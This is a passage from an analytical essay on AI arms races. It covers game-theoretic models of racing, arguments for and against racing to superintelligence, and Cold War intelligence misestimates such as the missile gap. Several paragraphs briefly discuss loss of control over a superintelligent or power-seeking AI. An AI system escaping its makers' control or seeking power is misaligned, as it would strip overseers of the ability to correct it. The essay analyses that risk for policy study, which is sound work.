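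| Who believes the two sides are equal | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Leader only; the laggard doesn't realise | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| Leader only; the laggard realises | 25 | 0 | 25 |

In the bottom row, the laggard knows the true odds and knows that the leader is about to overspend, so it sees no profit in competing and drops out. Total effort is then lower than if nobody had made a mistake. The usual claim that overestimating a rival feeds a race therefore holds only if the rival shares the error or at least does not notice it.

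Exaggerating a rival's strength also stops raising spending beyond a certain point. A government that is four times as strong as its rival, and assumes that the rival agrees with its estimates, spends 16 if it judges the rival's strength correctly. It spends 22 if it thinks the rival is half as strong as itself, and 25 if it thinks they are equal. But its spending falls back to 22 if it thinks the rival is twice as strong, and to 16 if it thinks the rival is four times as strong. Similarly, a government whose rival is twice as strong will spend less if it believes the gap is wider. In this model, an official who wanted a bigger AI budget would do best to say that the two countries were equally strong.

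Real governments may be less willing to give up than those in the model, which holds the prize fixed. A government that believes its rival is far ahead may also decide that losing would be worse than it had thought, which would raise its effort again. In the model, doubling the prize doubles effort at any ratio of strengths, whereas no mistake about strength can raise the leader's effort in this example above 25.

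An overestimate of a rival's strength seems to have mattered in the development of the atomic bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes part of the American haste to uncertainty about Germany's progress. It cites Albert Einstein's remark, printed in *Newsweek* in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. The remark shows that the belief influenced Einstein, though it doesn't show that Washington would have stopped had it known the same.

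A mistake about the prize can also change which game a government thinks it is playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating improves a country's chance of reaching AGI first but exposes both countries to the risk of a catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating against a slower rival is larger than the expected harm from that risk, and in an assurance game if it is smaller.

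Suppose that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, that accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and that the shared danger amounts to a loss of 3. The gain from accelerating is 2, which is less than the loss, so restraint can hold. A government that wrongly values first place at 20 more than second will calculate a gain of 4 and accelerate whatever its rival does. A rival that has made no mistake but expects this will also do better by accelerating, so one mistaken government is enough to start the race. The results of Abraham and colleagues do not cover this case, because they assume that both countries perceive the risks and rewards alike. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may not.

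### When more information raises the danger

Mistakes about strength can cause races, but the best-known formal model of an AI race suggests that giving competitors accurate information about strength can make matters worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability and then decides how careful to be. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus precautions, always wins. The winner's precautions determine the probability that its AI works safely instead of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team would mind a rival's success, from not at all to as much as a disaster.

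Armstrong and colleagues compare situations in which teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams at maximum enmity, when the range of possible capability is twice as wide as the range of possible precautions, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

Full information is dangerous here because it lets close competitors see that they are close. A leader that can see a rival just behind it will cut its precautions to stay ahead, however capable it is. When teams know only their own capability, those that believe they are weak take the most risks, and a reckless team wins only if the other is weak too. But if enmity and the range of capability are both halved, full information becomes safer than private information, with a risk of 42% against 56%.

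The assumption that the highest score always wins is strong because research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it in a model of two states by adding a parameter for decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance produces victory. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states are more careful. Full information is then safer than private information because a state that learns it is far behind has no reason to gamble. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, full information is more dangerous, as in the earlier result. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information, but it is unrealistic for a government that knows how many chips and engineers it has.

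Beliefs about how decisive a race is can change while it is under way. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb was achievable, and American spending rose steeply. The United States later conducted the first nuclear test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger. They suggest that a state might cut corners merely because it thought its rival believed the race was decisive.

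They also let some states mind a disaster less than others, and argue that autocracies may mind less than democracies. In their model, a democracy facing such a rival responds by lowering its own precautions. If American officials wrongly believed that Beijing cared little about AI accidents, they could do the same. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology races, gives the leader some reason for patience. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader that exaggerated its rival's hostility or ability could overlook this reason to wait.

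Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one historical example for each combination of gap and information. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, while the public launch of Sputnik sped up the American satellite programme. With only one case for each combination, the examples show that the mechanisms are possible but not how often they operate. South Africa's neighbours might not have raced even if they had known about the weapons.

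Neither model contains a mistaken belief in the strict sense. The competitors may not know each other's capabilities, but they all know the correct probability distribution from which those capabilities are drawn. The results therefore do not show that false beliefs are safe, only that correcting one can reduce or increase risk-taking. A government may relax if it discovers that a feared rival is far behind, or take more risks if it discovers that a neglected rival is close. Roussel and colleagues likewise conjecture that greater uncertainty about the capability gap would make a moratorium on superintelligence easier to sustain, but leave the question to future work.

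### Would a faster race be clearer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in "Racing Toward Clarity", an essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or how they will react. This uncertainty feeds the security dilemma, so a shorter period leaves less time for a fatal miscalculation. Once AGI exists, she thinks, governments could use it to simulate crises and foresee how a sanction or blockade would look to the other side. Rivals would need to share only some methods for testing and comparing forecasts, not their systems.

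Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as test results and the scale of training runs, even if the details stay secret. If so, a slow race would also provide much of the clarity she wants, but if not, going faster may leave governments more confused. Rendall and colleagues expect that, because AI is so hard to measure, different parties will reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models firms and not states, finds that the longer it takes rivals to see a firm's internal capabilities, the more tempted the firm is to break a joint slowdown, because it can build a larger lead before anyone responds. For any given delay, faster progress would make that hidden lead larger.

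Kreps concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides its own, and China might see an advantage in secrecy. She suggests small steps that others can check, such as tracking computing power and energy use. She also accepts that an AI system could reinforce a government's errors if officials treated its forecasts as neutral truth.

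In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. He and Kreps also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, a faster race could shorten the uncertain period only slightly.

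Another contributor, Karl Mueller, worries that a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Better information could prevent such an attack, which supports Kreps's position on openness, though not necessarily on speed.

Kreps and the formal models conflict partly because they address different harms. Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that begin in miscalculation, while Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the risk of an accident with the technology. A fast and open race between near equals could make a war of miscalculation less likely and an accident more likely.

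## Whether racing would pay if both governments judged correctly

A government that knew its rival's strength and intentions exactly would still have to decide whether racing was worthwhile. If it was, correcting the misperceptions would not stop either country from racing.

### A simple comparison

Suppose racing raises a government's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, and winning is worth 40 points more than losing. The average gain is 0.3 × 40, or 12 points. Suppose racing also adds a 0.1 risk of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 100 points, counting everything destroyed. The average loss is 10 points, so racing leaves the government 2 points better off on average. If winning is worth only 20 points more than losing, the average gain drops to 6 points and racing leaves the government 4 points worse off. Racing breaks even when winning is worth a little over 33 points more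 than losing.

The analysis so far assumes that the rival does not respond. If the rival races just as hard, the chance of winning returns to 0.5, so racing gains nothing, but the danger remains. The table compares each outcome with mutual restraint, assuming that a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first creates.

| Outcome for a government | Winning worth 40 more | Winning worth 20 more |
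|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +2 | −4 |
| Both race | −10 | −10 |
| It holds back while the rival races | −22 | −16 |

With the larger prize, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would race even if they judged everything correctly, and each would end up 10 points worse off than if both had held back. With the smaller prize, it is an assurance game, in which each government does better to hold back if the other does, so a government that overrates the prize can race by mistake.

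The result also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If it adds another 0.1, each side loses 20 in a mutual race. With the smaller prize, a government should then hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to act as billions of tireless scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence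 could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if AI systems improve their successors quickly enough.

He also thinks China could win. He says it can make good enough chips, and that over the previous decade it built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thinks it could steal any algorithms it lacked, because American laboratories were poorly protected.

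Much of this argument would still hold if Americans corrected their beliefs about China's aims. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that the party might behave responsibly. But he points to the camps in Xinjiang, the crackdown in Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan, and is unwilling to stake the survival of democracy on the party's goodwill. He adds that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent by giving it police and soldiers who never disobey.

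He sees safety as another reason to race, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point to make sure it could control its systems, and a country two months ahead could not. He considers a treaty fanciful, because governments that took the danger seriously would also see that a country that fell months behind might never catch up. In terms of the comparison above, he disputes the added risk of 0.1. If a comfortable lead let the winner halve that risk to 0.05, racing would be the better choice even for the smaller prize, by 6 to 5.

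Some writers accept that governments have an incentive to race but do not recommend it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In their account, the cost of getting AI to do a task falls much faster than the cost of having people check the result, and competition then pushes countries to deploy systems before anyone can verify that they are safe. They regard this as a trap that locks the world into a high-risk equilibrium.

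*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further by modeling countries that race even though they expect a net loss. Leading has a negative payoff once they account for the catastrophe, but following has an even lower one. The same is true in the left-hand column of the table, where a government prefers −10 to −22. The paper predicts that voluntary pauses will fail because they do not change these payoffs. If the paper is right, the race is what Van Evera calls a tragedy rather than a blunder.

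### Does the case defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and argues that this makes racing more dangerous. If an American project threatened to disarm China, Beijing would have good reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for Washington to avoid that risk. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese rival to race against. Washington might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely given the electricity, chips and staff it would need. Or China might think it could win, which implies a race so close that Aschenbrenner's safety margin would disappear.

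Loss of control creates a similar problem. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as powerful if its makers lost control of it. It would also have to improve very quickly to surpass every rival system, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Winning the race would not necessarily protect democracy either, because the few people in charge of such a system would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens.

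On this argument, anyone who raises the 40 in the comparison must also raise the risk of catastrophe or the harm it would do. This is a good reply to someone who cites decisive advantage and treats the dangers as minor. But it doesn't settle whether to race, because it doesn't show whether the prize or the expected loss grows faster. If both doubled, racing would still be the better choice, by 24 to 20.

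Rendall and colleagues find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to want those rules. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. A government that won a two-year lead and used none of it to improve safety would have taken the risks of racing without the benefit Aschenbrenner promised.

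*Against racing to AGI* inadvertently shows how much has to change before racing stops being attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone scores 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, but the dilemma remains, since 1 is still better than 0. Then they lower racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. Racing and restraint now score the same against a restrained rival, but racing still scores higher against a rival that races, so a government unsure of its rival would still race. Restraint becomes the better response to restraint only when they add the further benefits of cooperation.

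Their scores, which count the dangers only when both countries race, may understate their case, because a country racing alone could also lose control of its system. The authors take no position on what a government should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and think a government's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

A worked example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows why that likelihood matters. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. A government concerned only with its survival will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. But if the true chance of China going ahead is 5%, that misjudgment leads the government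 to double its danger from 5% to 10%. An agreement with reliable inspection could also make restraint the safer choice by bringing the chance below 10%. The example favors racing because it assumes that building first would remove the Chinese danger entirely.

### How long a lead would last

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a paper by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow development enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than the haste takes away. Abiri thinks that leads in AI disappear within months. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Abiri concedes that giving up the rules might be rational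 if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of a race because AI has no finish line. The United States could win the space race by landing on the Moon, but a country with better AI this year has to defend its lead next year. They argue that a lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or frightening it into permanent submission, and that politicians who want this should say so openly.

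They also think that a leader's advances can speed up its rivals' progress. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (a model that does extra computation on a problem before answering). The company said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

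Some technological leads have lasted much longer. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers learn on the job. Knowledge about AI spreads more easily, through published papers, staff who change employers and access to the models themselves. But AI also needs chips and electricity, and Arbel and Tokson accept that the United States might be able to sustain a lead in those.

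Whether a four-month lead matters depends on how much progress happens in that time. If AI made research ten times faster, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do today. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be decisive rests on this kind of acceleration. Arbel and Tokson reply that the follower would speed up too once its own systems could improve themselves. They also expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to slow the leader. The leader would stay ahead only if each improvement sped up the next so much that the follower could not make up for its late start.

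*Against racing to AGI* adds that a country might dominate rivals whose AI was 15 levels behind its own but not those only one level behind. A rival close to defeat could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its models. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, the paper puts AI companies at about level two or three, too low to keep out the most capable state hackers. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft could erase the American lead, so he wants laboratories locked down. If they stay open to theft, his case for racing is much weaker.

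People outside the AI companies cannot easily tell how much AI is already speeding up research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and concluded that its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR also found that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It has separately said that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Governments therefore lack a good measure of how much AI is speeding up research, which is among the most important things they need to know to judge how long a lead would last.

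### How much danger racing adds

In the simple comparison, racing for a prize of 40 is worthwhile only if it adds no more than a 12% risk of catastrophe. For a prize of 20, the limit is 6%. Present evidence can't distinguish a 6% risk from a 12% risk. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

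These estimates are of the total danger, but a government deciding whether to race needs to know how much danger racing would add. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous could still favour racing if the danger would be about the same at any speed. Supporters of racing argue that it would be, because researchers learn to control advanced AI by studying and using it, so slower development would also slow safety work.

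*Against racing to AGI* replies that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Much of their work is testing for dangerous behaviour, which does little good if nobody will stop development when a test finds it. Some of the dangers are also political, and better models will not by themselves produce an agreement that discourages the loser of a race from starting a war.

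How bad a catastrophe would be compared with defeat is partly a value judgment, so people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. An official who thought defeat as bad as catastrophe would value winning at 100 and race until the added risk reached 30%. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when considering the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes him as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

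## Cold War estimates of Soviet strength, too high and too low

In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to pull far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. Declassified estimates show how this belief in a "missile gap" arose and how long it took to correct.

### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955 American air attachés watched 28 new Bison bombers fly in an air show over Moscow, and Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that number. Its analysts estimated the Bison factory's output from its floor space, assumed two shifts of workers and a second factory, and concluded that by the early 1960s the Soviets could have at least 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

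Bird and Bird's CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how the agency's economists found that the Air Force had overestimated Soviet bomber production. In photographs, the bombers' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was making planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so it was producing only about half as many as the Air Force thought.

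The economists won the argument in late 1957, after the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Analysts could drop the bomber forecast and still believe that Moscow wanted a force able to destroy America's, because they assumed it had switched to missiles. They reused the bomber forecast's figure of 500 in a November 1957 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint official judgement, which said that the Soviets could have that many ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier in a crash programme. Kaplan found no solid evidence for this estimate.

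Five days before that estimate, a panel of outside experts had given President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report on how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. It is usually called the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman, and Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed it as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). The panel warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command on the ground. It wanted 600 ICBMs in the first American force instead of 80, and about three times as many missile submarines as planned. Including civil defence, its programme would have cost $44 billion over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. Yet the panel complained of having "too few solid facts" about what the Soviets could do.

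Eisenhower did not adopt the programme. In 1958 he asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap too.

### The services disagree

By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the real number was much higher and that CIA staff were misleading their director. Investigators found no extra tests. Lanphier replied that six could not be right, because his company needed about 20 tests to make a missile reliable and the Soviets were forecast to have 100 missiles within a year or two. He was right that the test count and the forecast conflicted, but the error was in the forecast.

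Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, also noticed that, judging by American experience, a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan. The Air Force thought American intelligence was missing other sites. Strategic Air Command officers showed photographs of barns and medieval monasteries that they believed concealed missiles.

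The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* describes three possible Soviet programmes because the intelligence agencies could not agree on a single forecast in August 1960. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, favoured a forecast of 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The agencies acknowledged that they had too little direct evidence and had relied partly on what Soviet planners would probably want. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

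### What the satellites found

The Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which ended the flights over their territory. That August the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The early photographs showed little sign of a large missile force, but they left much of the country uncovered, so people could still believe in hidden missiles. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. By the summer, satellites had shown that many suspected sites contained no missiles.

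The 21 September estimate in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) settled the matter by putting the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The table compares successive forecasts with the CIA's later count, using Bird and Bird's collection, the two State Department texts and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

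| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
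| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Actual** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

With good photographs, the agencies forecast accurately nearly two years ahead. The September estimate also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so America's allies still had good reason to be afraid even as the missile gap disappeared.

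### Kennedy's campaign and the missiles America built

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, considers "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival" his most powerful line. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the idea that anyone had withheld the truth about the gap from Kennedy, though a popular story holds that he learned it only after taking office. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, notes that Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to the lower ones that Eisenhower's officials gave Congress.

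Choosing the most frightening figure and leaving out the others is threat inflation. But Kennedy was also misinformed. Even the CIA director's forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times too high, so an honest candidate who used it could still have alarmed voters.

In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States, as Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* recorded. The build-up still went ahead, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

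His remark supports the view that misperception drove the race, but the timing complicates that view. The administration settled the final number of missiles after learning that the gap did not exist. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes that number largely to political bargaining, including with an Air Force that wanted many more. There was also a respectable argument for caution. The Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year after mid-1963, according to the September 1961 estimate, though it gave no forecast for that period. Silos and submarines take years to build, so an official who waited for proof of a Soviet expansion might have responded too late.

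### Why the estimates were so high

Part of the error came from treating what the Soviets could build as what they would build. Politicians then compared this possible Soviet force with the force the United States actually planned. Thielmann notes that in January 1960 the Pentagon first gave Congress an estimate of what the Soviets would probably build. By then, the Soviets had decided against deploying many of their first ICBMs. The missile worked, but it was huge and its fuel could not be kept in the tanks for long, so they waited for a better one. American analysts saw the tests continue and assumed the Soviets would deploy the missile widely.

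Where evidence was missing, US analysts relied on their beliefs about Soviet aims. Air Force analysts calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy their presumed targets, then interpreted the factory data to fit that number. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, told The Real News Network that he and his colleagues thought of Soviet leaders as Hitler with nuclear weapons. They assumed such leaders would build missiles as fast as they could.

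Institutional interest explains much of the disagreement between the services. A large Soviet missile force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so low estimates suited them. Their estimates were the closest to the truth, but many officials discounted them as self-interested. Institutional interest does not explain why almost everyone's estimates were too high, since the CIA had no missiles to buy and its forecasts were still much too high.

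Secrecy also stopped experts from correcting one another. After 1958 the CIA no longer sent its annual estimates to contractors, so RAND relied mainly on the Air Force. RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles and thought these numbers were low, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The bluff hid Soviet weakness for a few years, but it also helped Americans who wanted a larger arsenal.

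### The German bomb and Team B

The fear of a German atomic bomb was a more reasonable mistake. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl think that American scientists were right to push for the Manhattan Project in 1942, given how little they knew. In June of that year Hitler decided against a crash programme, because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years and Germany needed the resources for the war.

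Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence might have delayed the American bomb. But the project continued even after American investigators found German papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody else left. The United States was still fighting Japan, and by then the bomb had supporters with other reasons to finish it.

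In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let outside experts write a rival assessment of Soviet aims. The group, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, accused the CIA of understating the Soviet threat through mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and plans as you do. Team B argued that because Americans saw nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent, they had overlooked Soviet plans to fight and win a nuclear war.

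The criticism had some merit, since Soviet military writers did discuss how to win such a war. But Team B's own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. When it found no evidence of a Soviet system for tracking submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

Americans also worried in these years about a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008), Pavel Podvig concluded that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that no such window existed.

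### Soviet fears of a surprise attack

Soviet leaders also misjudged the West. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, ordered intelligence officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, in an operation called RYaN. Officers in London had to watch for lights burning late in government offices and for unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for Britain, said that his colleagues did not believe in the danger but reported the alarming details that Moscow requested. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation of the danger.

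In November 1983, during an exercise named Able Archer 83, NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons, and the Soviets placed some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians and intelligence officers still disagree about how dangerous this was. The CIA concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed, saying that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Eastern European archives to argue that Warsaw Pact governments had understood the exercise and that RYaN, the Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, was hardly working yet.

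RYaN is good evidence that Soviet leaders took the possibility of an American attack seriously. The evidence that Able Archer nearly started a war is much weaker, because nobody has produced a record of the top leadership preparing to strike. Soviet fear surprised some Americans. That month, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one.

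### When the estimates were too low

In March 1963 American agencies saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). A later estimate, also published by the State Department, forecast 250 to 350 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1965. By October 1972 the Soviets had an estimated 1,527, according to a declassified document on The Black Vault. That was about 45% more than the United States had.

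The strategist Albert Wohlstetter emphasised this reversal. His 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" had helped to make fears of a Soviet first strike respectable. In 1974 he compared American defence secretaries' forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed, and found that most had been too low. He concluded that exaggerated American fears could not have been driving the arms race. According to a later essay in his collected papers, the Soviets tripled their spending on strategic forces while the United States cut its own by two-thirds.

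A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that American experts had usually overestimated the danger over the previous 20 years, and that Soviet strength had rarely exceeded their worst-case estimates. The disagreement is partly about which years and weapons to count. Wohlstetter's comparison leaves out the missile gap, which predates the forecasts he examined, and the number of launchers is a poor guide to the missiles' accuracy. But his finding shows that American officials did not always exaggerate. The embarrassment of 1961 may even have made them too wary of overestimating.

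The American build-up may have provoked the Soviet one, in which case a false missile gap helped to create a real one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) rejects this "action-reaction" account and the belief that American restraint would have ended the race. The timing gives the institute's view some support, because the Soviets kept adding launchers for years after the American total stopped rising in 1967. But the Soviets had been behind for years, so they also had a reason to catch up and then to want a margin.

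Sometimes governments underestimate a danger because they don't want to act on the evidence. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had far greater powers than any treaty between equals would allow. Their final report in 1927 concluded that Germany had never disarmed and had never meant to. According to the essay in Wohlstetter's papers, Britain and France let the matter drop, partly because they hoped for a new disarmament agreement.

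The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most troubling example of an underestimate. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviets then greatly expanded their programme, much of it within Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. American intelligence suspected a treaty violation, but Western governments did not grasp how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

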